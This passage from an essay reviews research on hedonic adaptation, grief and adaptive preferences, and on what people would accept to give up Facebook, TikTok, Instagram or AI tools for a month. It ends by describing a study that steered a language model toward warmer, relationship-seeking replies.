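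That may not make the forecasts worse evidence of value. The woman would probably find it easier to accept the park's closure if the city were building a children's hospital there than if a developer had bribed an official. But she would lose the same park in both cases, so a forecast that ignored her ability to accept the loss might be a better guide to how much she valued the park than her mood a year later.

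A person's general mood may not reflect even a terrible loss. Levine and colleagues describe a diary study in which people's everyday emotions were much the same a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as before them. When asked about the attacks, however, the same people reported intense sadness, anger and anxiety. Levine and colleagues add that bereaved parents may eventually feel extreme distress only when they think of their child, which doesn't mean that the child's death has stopped mattering to them.

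Forecasts can also be too low. Merkle cites a 1995 finding by Loewenstein and Adler that people who don't yet have an object underestimate how reluctant they will be to part with it. A survey could therefore overstate how strongly people would feel the loss of things they already have, understate it for things they might later get, and so rank the two in the wrong order.

A surveyor could reduce some of these errors by asking the woman separately how bad she expects to feel when she thinks about the park and how often she expects to think about it. Her first answer would probably be more accurate than her second. For the second, the surveyor could ask people on a street that lost its park a few years ago how often they still think about it.

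## How reactions to loss fade

People who lost a park a few years ago probably mind less than they did in the first month. Psychologists call it hedonic adaptation when a feeling fades while the circumstance that caused it stays the same. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) applies the term to good circumstances as well as bad ones. If people adapted completely to every loss, a researcher who waited long enough before asking would conclude from their reactions that nothing they had lost was worth keeping.

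A higher rating on a survey doesn't always mean that someone feels better. Suppose the woman opposite the park rates her mornings at 3 out of 10 in the first month and at 7 two years later. She may be enjoying them more, which is hedonic adaptation. She may feel the same as before but mean something different by a 7 because she now compares her mornings with that first bad month, which psychologists call scale recalibration. Or she may have come to care about other things, such as the birds on the canal, so her life now goes well by standards she didn't have before.

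An old explanation of adaptation is that people judge each experience against the average of their earlier ones. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces this idea to the psychologist Harry Helson, who developed it for perception. For example, someone used to lifting light boxes finds a medium one heavy, but finds it light after weeks of lifting heavy boxes. Applied to loss, this means that the average people judge against shifts as they have new experiences after the loss.

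In the earlier example, residents scored their street at 100 with the park and at 85 without it, once they had found other things to do, so the park's removal value was 15. Suppose the loss they feel is the gap between their reference point and the street's current score, and the reference point starts at 100 and moves halfway towards 85 each year. They feel a loss of 15 at first, 7.5 after one year and less than 1 after four. The removal value is still 15, because the street would still be that much better with the park.

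### What people adapt to

In the best-known study of adaptation, from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 others for comparison. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less unhappy than the researchers had expected, but Lucas (2007) points out in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* that the average person in the comparison group was happier than about 78% of them. The study also measured each person only once, so it could not show anyone adapting. Many people nevertheless took it to mean that we adapt to almost anything.

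Panel studies can show how reactions to loss fade because they ask the same people the same questions every year, including the years before a loss. Lucas used one from Germany with almost 40,000 people and one from Britain with more than 27,000. On average, widows and widowers took around seven years to return to within about 0.15 points of their earlier life satisfaction. Unemployment and divorce seemed to lower people's satisfaction permanently. Among people who became severely disabled, satisfaction fell by more than a standard deviation and did not recover.

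People vary widely around these averages. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people through marriage and widowhood and found that some adapted far more than others. Marriage had almost no lasting effect on average, yet about three in five people reported a lasting change of at least half a point in either direction.

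People who suffer a loss are sometimes less satisfied than others even before it happens. People who later divorced were already less satisfied than those who stayed married, and this earlier difference accounts for about half of the usual gap between the two groups. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* (2020) followed 355 East Germans for two decades and found that those who had ever been unemployed were less satisfied in every survey, even in 2016, when only 2% were out of work. Some of them may also have been less satisfied before they lost a job.

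By contrast, *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* (2022) compared people who had been through stressful events with similar people who had not, and found that life satisfaction, self-esteem and three other measures stayed fairly stable over a year. It sorted events into three broad categories, which could hide the effects of rare and severe ones. The panel evidence is stronger for particular losses, and it rules out correcting every reaction with a single rate of fading, because people seem to recover more fully from a death than from losing a job.

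### Dialysis and everyday mood

Haemodialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually in three sessions a week of about three hours each. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared the moods of 49 patients, who had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years, with those of 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, typically once in each 90-minute period of the day. They rated how they had felt just before each beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The researchers also asked both groups to estimate their average mood under various conditions.

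| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The difference in measured mood was not statistically significant, though the study was probably large enough to detect a difference of 0.23. Healthy people expected dialysis to put them 1.05 points below their typical week, about eight times the measured difference. Patients, in turn, overestimated how happy they would be if they had never been ill. They predicted an average mood of 1.16, but the average among healthy people was much lower. So even people who have adapted to a loss may not realise how much they have adapted.

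Nobody measured the patients' moods before they fell ill, and only 35% of the patients the researchers approached took part. Those who declined reported a similar average mood (0.74), which makes it less likely that only cheerful patients joined.

Scale recalibration is harder to rule out, since "very pleasant" may mean something more modest to a person on dialysis. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a test of this with two other illnesses, diabetes and emphysema. Patients and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. If the patients had lowered their standards, they should have rated these circumstances higher than healthy people did, but they didn't. They also ranked their own illness as less serious, relative to the other circumstances, than healthy people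 did. Another of Loewenstein and Ubel's studies found that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do. Recalibration happens, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between patients' ratings and healthy people's expectations.

### Colostomies and years of life

Loewenstein and Ubel's main evidence that people care about more than their moods comes from patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. These patients reported moods similar to other people's. The researchers asked them to imagine having ten years to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowel function for the rest. The median answer was 18 months. In an earlier study that Loewenstein and Ubel cite, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for normal kidneys,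 even though they would have had little reason to want them if they cared only about their moods.

Economists call the value that people's choices imply *decision utility*, and the quality of their experience as they live it *experienced utility*. Giving up 18 of 120 months to live without a colostomy implies that a year with one is worth 102/120, or 0.85, of a year without. Comparing moods would suggest the two years are worth nearly the same.

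Perhaps the patients would give up so much only because they overestimate how happy a cure would make them, as the dialysis patients did. Loewenstein and Ubel's group tested a version of this idea by having people think about good and bad events in their own past, and whether the feelings had lasted as long as expected. Afterwards, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly. But in a later experiment, the same exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would take, to avoid a disability. Loss aversion doesn't explain the 18 months either. It should make the patients offer less, because they would be losing months of life and gaining a working bowel.

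Loewenstein and Ubel think that people want things besides good moods, such as meaning and the ability to do many different things. They mention a study in which people compared two lives that differed in the quality of care during the last 30 days. Three quarters would shorten a healthy life in at least one case to get better care at the end. For improvements in pain relief, control, say over treatment and family support together, they would give up a median of 8.3 months. If only the total amount of good feeling mattered, one better month seems unlikely to make up for losing that much healthy life.

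Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed. Although these former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, they valued life with one much less than current patients did, and about as little as members of the public who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients were relying on a theory of how bad it must have been instead of remembering it. Alternatively, they may have regained things that current patients no longer think about.

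Hope also affects adaptation. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, which was permanent for 30 of them and potentially reversible for 41. Over six months, average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 out of 7 in the permanent group. It fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group, although this could be due to chance. The two groups had similar symptoms. People who expect to recover what they lost may put off adjusting to life without it.

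Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end, and nobody could assign the operations at random. But if the result holds, a system that measured a loss by later unhappiness would rate the temporary loss worse than the permanent one, although almost anyone would choose the temporary one.

### Whose answer should count in health care

Health economists have to decide whether to use patients' answers or the public's. Many compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as some fraction. Members of the public often give a lower fraction than patients do. Loewenstein and Ubel reported in 2008 that Britain used the public's answers when deciding which new drugs to pay for. The argument for this is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might one day need it. The objection is that most of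 the public are guessing what the illness is like. Patients know, but once they have adapted to it, their answers can make a cure look less valuable.

Suppose the public values a year with some illness at 0.6 of a healthy year, and patients value it at 0.8. Curing someone who has ten years to live is then worth 4 quality-adjusted years using the public's value and 2 using the patients'. Saving the life of someone who will live another ten years with the illness is worth 6 using the public's value and 8 using the patients'. Using patients' values instead of the public's therefore gives more weight to keeping people with the illness alive and less to curing them.

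The size of the disagreement depends on the illness. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports values of 0.69 from patients and 0.59 from the public for the most severe form of this bowel disease, but about the same values from both groups for the mild forms. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found the opposite gap for pain. People in pain gave their condition a lower value than other people did, perhaps because outsiders cannot see pain. Patients can also expect too much improvement. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with spinal cord injuries rated their health only slightly higher at the last interview than at the first, less than half the gain they had predicted.

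Loewenstein and Ubel propose combining the two kinds of evidence. A random sample of the public would learn how patients feel from day to day, take time to discuss it, and then say what they would give up to avoid the illness. This seems better than asking people who know nothing about it. But an experiment by Loewenstein and Ubel suggests that learning about adaptation may not change people's answers much, either because they can't absorb the information or because mood was never their main concern.

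### Recovering from a death

*Love and Death* (2007), by the philosopher Dan Moller, applies the question to marriage, drawing on research showing that many widowed people, sometimes most, function normally again within months. In one study, nearly half did not have even mild depression. The German panel suggests a much slower recovery, possibly because it measured satisfaction with life, which may stay low after symptoms of depression lift.

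Someone could be willing to die for her husband and still be fairly cheerful a year after his death. Moller argues that people who recover this quickly had cared a lot about their spouses, because they had made sacrifices for them and suffered over even their small misfortunes. People also rationalise their way past being refused tenure, and nobody thinks they were indifferent to it.

Moller thinks that quick recovery shows a spouse to have been less important than the couple believed. A baseball player is important to a team if it struggles without him, so if the team replaces him and keeps winning, he mattered less than everyone thought, however fond of him they were. Similarly, widowed people who soon remarry seem to have needed a companion more than they needed the particular spouse they lost.

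This is close to the idea of removal value, but Moller judges the difference mainly by the survivor's happiness. People with colostomies were about as happy as anyone else but would still have given up years of life for a cure. A contented widower might give up almost anything to have his wife back. His recovery shows that he can be happy without her, but that isn't enough to show how much she mattered.

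Moller also worries that people who stop feeling a loss can no longer fully grasp it. He thinks emotions are part of how we perceive value, and he imagines a "Super-resilient" species whose members would walk through fire for their spouses, but who shrug and see what is on television when a spouse drops dead. Most of us find this disturbing, so it seems people can recover too well. The opposite extreme is a species that feels a death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. Few people would want to live like that either, and Moller accepts that our actual resilience may be best for us overall. He claims only that it weakens our grasp of what we have lost. If he is right, someone's feelings long after a loss are worse evidence of its size than their feelings soon after.

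In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Smuts thinks the main trouble is that we will stop caring about the person we lost, more than that we will be blind to their past importance. A researcher who interviews widowed people after their grief has gone can still treat their judgement as good evidence if they see how much the marriage mattered, even though they have stopped caring. If they can no longer see this, their judgement is unreliable too.

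Marušić's *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018) starts from his grief for his mother, which passed almost entirely. Her death was the reason for his grief, and she is still dead, so he seems to be ignoring a reason that is as good as ever. Yet it does not seem wrong to grieve less as time passes. He considers four solutions to this puzzle and finds them all inadequate.

Other philosophers think the puzzle comes from a mistake about what grief is. Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023), in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object*, argue that grief is a response to something that unfolds over time, including the loss of possibilities that depended on the relationship. A widow may discover these one by one, when she cooks for two or gets an invitation addressed to them both. On this view, grief can fade because she has taken in much of what she lost. It may also fade because sadness requires attention,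 which other things also need. A father with small children has good reason to think about their breakfast, even though his wife's death is as sad as it was.

George Bonanno and colleagues, psychologists whose work Moller uses, regard quick recovery as a sign of healthy resilience, not of denial or any other failure. They may well be right about health, and their view is compatible with Moller's claim that something is lost. None of these writers treats fading grief as a sign that the death has become less bad. A system that lowered its estimate of a marriage's value as the survivor's sadness faded would conflict with all of their views.

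### People who have learned to expect little

People can also begin adapting to a loss before anyone asks them about it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term *adaptive preference* for cases where people stop wanting something because they cannot have it, without noticing that this is the reason. The economist Amartya Sen argued that such preferences make happiness and desire unreliable measures of how well the very poor are doing. Sen's evidence included a 1944 survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group.

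Suppose a health authority has to close one of two village clinics. The first opens every day, and residents are furious at the idea of losing it. The second opens twice a month, and its patients, who are sicker and have never had anything better, say they will manage. A system that learned from the strength of these reactions would tend to protect people who are used to having a lot. It would close the second clinic, even if people there were more likely to die as a result.

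Elster suggests that if people's preferences change back when their options do, they had probably adapted rather than learned. By this test, the current colostomy patients' relatively high valuations look adaptive, because former patients' valuations were much lower. But the former patients may have forgotten what living with a colostomy was like, in which case the current patients' valuations are more reliable.

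Calling people's preferences adaptive can also be a way of ignoring them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using the idea to dismiss disabled people who say they are content, because this assumes that disability is bad for them when their testimony is evidence on that very question. The objection is weaker in the clinic case, because death rates don't depend on what people are used to. Without such evidence, the authority could open the second clinic every day for a year and then ask its patients about losing it. Answers from both villages would then include some endowment effect.

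### When to ask

Reactions in the first days after a loss are strong partly because the change is sudden. Luhmann and Intelisano describe opponent-process theory, a 1974 theory that the end of any pleasant experience sets off an unpleasant reaction that peaks quickly and then weakens. If the theory is right, the first reaction includes a rebound that is weak evidence of how good the thing was for the person. The first reaction also comes before people have found substitutes. They have usually found some a year or two later, but by then their reference point has moved too.

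Adding up the feelings over the whole period does not solve the problem. In the example of the moving reference point, the woman's yearly feelings of loss were 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on, which add up to 30. If a neighbour starts at 15 but keeps only a quarter of the feeling each year, the neighbour's total is 20. They lost the same park and minded equally at first, so their totals differ only because they adapt at different speeds.

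The choice of day also matters, because dialysis patients report more symptoms on treatment days than on other days, according to *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* (2024). Riis and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling randomly over a week. But random sampling can still miss occasional spikes of grief, like those of the bereaved parents, so a researcher would have to ask about them directly.

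The right question, and the right time to ask it, therefore depend on how the answer will be used. A city that wants to know how much help residents need should ask them in the first few months how they feel. If it is deciding whether to restore the park, it would do better to wait until residents have tried the alternatives, then ask what they would give up to have the park back and why. It should also tell them whether restoration is still possible, since hoping for the park's return could keep them from adjusting.

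No single moment gives people the clearest view of their loss. In the first month, the woman remembers the park vividly but knows little about living without it. After two years she has learned a great deal about that, but she has begun to forget the park. Her feelings and possibly her values have also changed, so neither answer is simply a better-informed version of the other.

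## Paying people to go without: social media and AI tools

Researchers can question people both before and after a loss by paying them to give something up for a month and asking for their price at the start and at the end. Economists have done this with Facebook, and have asked people about similar deals for TikTok, Instagram and AI chatbots. These prices are probably the closest thing so far to the data that developers would collect if they wanted AI systems to learn from losses.

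### How to price a month without something

People who expect to bargain will exaggerate how much they need to be paid, so the procedure has to reward honesty. The usual procedure comes from a 1964 paper by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Each participant names the smallest payment they would accept to give up the service, and a computer picks an offer at random. If the offer is higher than that amount, they give up the service and receive the full offer, and if it is lower, they keep the service and receive no payment.

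Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $80 to someone. If she says she would need $120 to give it up and the computer offers $100, she misses the chance to get $100 for something worth $80 to her. If she says $50 and the computer offers $60, she has to give up Facebook for $20 less than it is worth to her. Saying $80 avoids both mistakes. Exaggerating can't raise her payment, because the computer sets it.

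Large online surveys often use a simpler method in which each person accepts or refuses a single offer, and the amount varies from person to person. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, explored such surveys for free digital services. They compared the results with those of experiments in which participants had to give up Facebook to get the money.

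With either method, the researcher can draw a curve showing what share of people would keep the service at each amount offered to give it up. The area under the curve is the average willingness to accept (WTA). Economists treat this average as the *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it.

Suppose five users would each need at least $2, $5, $10, $83 and $400, respectively, to go without a service. All five would refuse an offer of $1, three would refuse $7, and one would refuse $100. If we plot the number who refuse at each price, the area under the curve is $100 per user, the mean of the five amounts, while the median is $10.

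### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, offered to pay 2,743 Americans who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day to stay off it for the four weeks ending just after the November 2018 midterm elections, and asked them to name their price. Before naming it, everyone deactivated their account for 24 hours, so that the price would not include the nuisance of switching it off.

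The median willingness to accept (WTA) was $100 and the mean was $180. Both figures are weighted to make the sample resemble Facebook's American users, and the mean counts every answer above $1,000 as $1,000. Almost a fifth of participants wanted more than $500. If the 172 million American users valued four weeks of Facebook at $180 on average, the total would be $31 billion.

Nearly every offer was $102 or nothing. This let the researchers run a randomised experiment among the 61% of participants who would accept less than $102. Of these, 580 got the $102 offer and 1,081 did not. The researchers regularly checked public profile pages and found that the accounts of those who got the offer were deactivated 90% of the time.

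After four weeks, deactivation had raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. People reported slightly more happiness and life satisfaction, and less depression and anxiety. Their life satisfaction was 0.56 points higher on a scale with a maximum of 21. Their answers to text messages asking how they felt at that moment showed no significant difference.

Leaving Facebook gave people an extra hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised.

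About 80% of those who deactivated Facebook for four weeks said the break had been good for them. The deactivation group was also slightly more likely than the comparison group to think people would miss Facebook if they used it less. One participant had expected to miss other people's daily news and "really didn't miss it at all". Another, who relied on Facebook for company, felt cut off.

### Why the price and the mood disagree

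Like the colostomy patients, Facebook users may want things besides a good mood, such as following the news, organising a charity or keeping in touch with a relative. A price of $100 could therefore be accurate even though leaving made people slightly happier.

The prices and the well-being scores also come partly from different people. The mean of $180 includes people who wanted more than $102, but none of them took part in the comparison of well-being. Among those who took part, Allcott and colleagues found no consistent sign that leaving was worse for people with higher prices. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show how leaving would have affected someone who wanted $500.

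Some people may also have set their price too high because they did not know what a month without Facebook would be like. To test this, the researchers twice asked participants their price for staying off Facebook for another four weeks. They asked first at the start, just after participants learned whether they would get the $102, and again after the first four weeks.

Over the month, the price fell among those who had left Facebook. It rose in the comparison group, perhaps because the second period included Thanksgiving. The difference between the two changes was $14 to $18, or up to 14%.

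There are at least three possible reasons for this fall.

- Using Facebook may be a habit, so that people want it less after a month away.
- People may have learned that life without it was better than they expected.
- They may have mispredicted their own tastes, by assuming that they would want Facebook as much in November as they did in October. Economists call this projection bias.

Habit alone does not explain the fall in price if people understand their own habits. Someone who knew that a month away would weaken the habit would have named the lower price for the second month from the start. So participants did not foresee at least part of the change. The experiment can't separate learning from projection bias, however, so it isn't clear whether the later price is better informed or only reflects different tastes.

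The fall may also be smaller than 14%. Hearing the $102 offer seems to have raised the prices people asked for the second month, although some said that eight weeks away would be much harder to arrange than four. If the offer's effect wore off during the month, prices would have fallen even if people had learned nothing about Facebook.

Even a full 14% reduction would lower the mean only from $180 to about $155. People who had just spent four weeks without Facebook, and mostly thought it had done them good, still wanted a substantial payment to stay off it longer. Several weeks later, they reported using the mobile app about 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. But among iPhone users who copied their usage time from their phone's settings, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant.

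A system trained on the prices would work hard to keep people on Facebook, while one trained on their later verdicts would encourage most of them to take a break. The verdicts have the advantage of coming after the experience, but they are narrower in scope, since someone can be glad to have spent a month away and still not want to leave for good.

### The 2020 election experiments

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on mood again in two much larger experiments, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, recruited the participants and deactivated their accounts. All the participants had said they would leave for $25 a week.

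The researchers randomly chose 27% of participants and offered them $150 to stay away for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because both groups knew they were in a study about leaving social media, it was less likely that one group would give more favourable answers to please the researchers. The design also means that the results measure the effect of five additional weeks away, compared with a group that had already had a short break.

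Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

These effects are small. Averaged across the two platforms and three emotions, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect was just over a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

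*No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), an article in the magazine Reason, quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson's view that an effect needs to reach 0.21 standard deviations to be distinguishable from noise, and 0.41 before people might notice it. These were randomised experiments, and a large one can reliably detect an average effect below 0.21, although Ferguson is right that trivial relationships can become statistically significant in large datasets. His second threshold is more relevant, since few people would notice a change of 0.06.

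Even if leaving Facebook has no true effect on happiness, that still conflicts with the prices people asked. In 2018, half of users wanted at least $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. If that money was compensation for expected unhappiness, people should have become less happy when they left, but on average they did not in either year.

Tracking software on some participants' phones also showed that about three quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did essentially all of the time saved by leaving Instagram. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other substitutes more than with life away from a phone. That is the right comparison for estimating the removal value of Instagram alone, but the result is weak evidence of what would happen if someone lost every social media app at once.

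### Leaving alone and leaving together

In the Facebook experiments, each person left while nearly all their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students about leaving alone and about leaving with everyone else at their university. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users three questions, each about deactivating their account for four weeks.

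The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform while other students stayed. They then asked how much students would need if all the other participating students were also being asked to leave for money. Finally, they asked whether students would want every participating student's account deactivated, including their own, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that.

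| Average value to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leaving when others have offers to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone's account deactivated | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

On the third question, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something to have everyone's accounts deactivated. The median Instagram user would have needed a small payment to accept this. Most students who didn't use the platforms would also have paid to have other people's accounts deactivated.

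The averages for TikTok show how the same person can want payment to leave and also be willing to pay for everyone to leave. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to users, then using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24, because they would pay $24 for everyone to leave. They would need to be paid $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without it must be worth $55 less, or −$79.

| | Value to the average TikTok user |
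|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone has it, including this user | −$24 |
| Everyone has it except this user | −$79 |

Given the choice between the last two situations, the user stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Among users who wished the platform could be switched off for their whole network, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave this as their main reason.

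Adding up individual losses would therefore give the wrong value for removing TikTok from a campus. For 100 average users, the losses would total $5,500, but together those users would pay $2,400 to have everyone's accounts deactivated. Separate losses added up to too little for the two cafés, because each could replace the other, but they add up to too much here because part of what each person fears losing is their place among people who still have the app.

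Which price to use depends on the decision. An AI assistant advising one student on whether to delete TikTok should use the individual price, since the student's friends will still be on the app. A university deciding whether to block TikTok for everyone should use the collective price. A dataset that recorded only "loss of TikTok: $55" would not contain enough information for the university's decision.

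The answers to the second question suggest that an agreement to leave together might not last. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok even when everyone else had an offer to leave. Perhaps they liked being among the few who still had it, or used it mainly to follow people outside the university. In either case, each would have a reason to go back after the others had left.

### How far to trust the collective price

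Nobody experienced the collective loss, because the researchers never recruited the two thirds of a university's students that they said would trigger a campus-wide deactivation. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of the deactivation happening at about 45%, so many probably took the question seriously, but their answers are still forecasts.

The sample may also over-represent critics of social media. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined.

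The first question did not allow negative answers, since anyone who wants to leave on their own can do so for free. This could have made the gap between the individual and collective prices look larger than it was. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that everyone who needed no payment would have paid $210 to leave. Even then, the average price for leaving on one's own was positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

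A general dislike of apps, technology companies or other people's phone habits doesn't explain the students' answers. The researchers asked users of navigation apps such as Google Maps the same questions. These users valued everyone having the apps less than having one themselves, but the collective value was still clearly positive. Disapproval of social media in particular might explain part of the students' answers, though.

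It is less clear which platform users would rather be without. TikTok users were more willing than Instagram users to pay for a campus-wide removal, but only 33% of them said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users said the same of Instagram. Losing an app on one campus for a month is different from losing it everywhere permanently, and people may rank the two platforms differently in each case.

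### What people would take to give up AI tools

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month. Each person considered a single offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to the answers, using the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in a reward model. Here it gives the probability that someone accepts an offer of p dollars:

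P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

The survey determines α and β. The median WTA is the offer with a 50% chance of acceptance, and the mean is the area under the curve of refusal probability from $0 to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Median WTA for a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean WTA for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Estimated US users | 99 million | 115 million |
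| Estimated consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users wanted far more money than the rest. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Counting each refusal as $500 adds $60 to the mean, nearly half of its value.

That $60 also depends on the researchers' choice of $500 as the highest offer. If the people who refused $500 would have wanted $2,000, the mean would rise by another $180, to about $305, but the median would not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 limit conservative, which is fair if people meant what they said. But some may have refused every offer because they disliked the question or could not see how to avoid AI tools at work.

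The offers were hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access. A person who refuses an imaginary $200 might accept real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that any such bias would probably be similar in both surveys, making the increase more reliable than either survey's estimate. The 2025 median of $3.39 calls for extra caution because the survey made no offers between $1 and $10, so the figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers chose.

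Using card payments, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. This is only a partial check on the mean of $124.50, and doesn't contradict it. Most services have a free version, so a subscription is evidence of what the extra features are worth to someone, not of how much they would mind losing AI altogether.

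The March 2026 survey may have attracted unusually keen users. About a quarter of respondents (25.5%) had a paid subscription. If 56% of adults use generative AI, as the survey's researchers assume, then the 2.9% of all consumers who pay for it are only about 5% of users. Employers pay for some subscriptions, which would explain part of the difference. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high price, so if the sample did include too many keen users, the mean is too high for the average user.

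Egan and colleagues also found that people care much less about which AI service they have than about having one at all. The survey asked about losing all of them. Losing only ChatGPT would probably matter much less to most people, since they could switch to Gemini or Claude, just as people who left Instagram switched to other apps.

Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?* continues the estimates and puts the yearly surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The surplus grew after March because the number of users rose, even though the average value per user fell slightly. The average may have fallen because newer users need AI less, but existing users may also have come to value it less.

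All these prices are for giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A translator might want $300 for a month without AI because her competitors would work faster and take her clients. If every translator had to stop using it, she might accept much less, or even prefer that arrangement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask what people would want if everyone had to stop, so their estimates can't separate the benefit of using AI from the disadvantage of being the only one without it.

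## When people miss an AI system

Companies regularly replace or alter the AI systems they run, so some users have actually lost one, unlike the people who put a price on a month without AI but did not have to give it up. Some of these users have reacted as if a friend had died. Their distress could mean that the system was good for them, or only that they had come to depend on it.

### Wanting and liking

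Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it or continue it. The two usually go together, but one can change without the other. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge use the distinction to explain addiction, in which someone's craving for a drug may grow even though their enjoyment of it does not.

Suppose one man's weekly card game ends and another man's favourite slot machine is removed. The first man loved the game, while the second had stopped enjoying the machine months earlier but still played it every night. On the first evening without their routines, both are restless and would pay to have them back. A surveyor who recorded only these reactions would treat the two losses as equal. Asking each man how much he had enjoyed his last few sessions would reveal the difference.

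Even so, wanting something without liking it doesn't prove dependence. A daughter who nursed her father for a year may have enjoyed little of it and still have good reason to miss it.

### A month of daily conversations

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to an AI system repeatedly. They had 2,026 British adults talk to a system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how "relationship-seeking" the system was, meaning how much it joked, expressed feelings, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user.

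They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it processes text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and personal and the other formal. Adding the vector made warm, personal replies more likely, and subtracting it made formal ones more likely. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style, models given written instructions became about four points less relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

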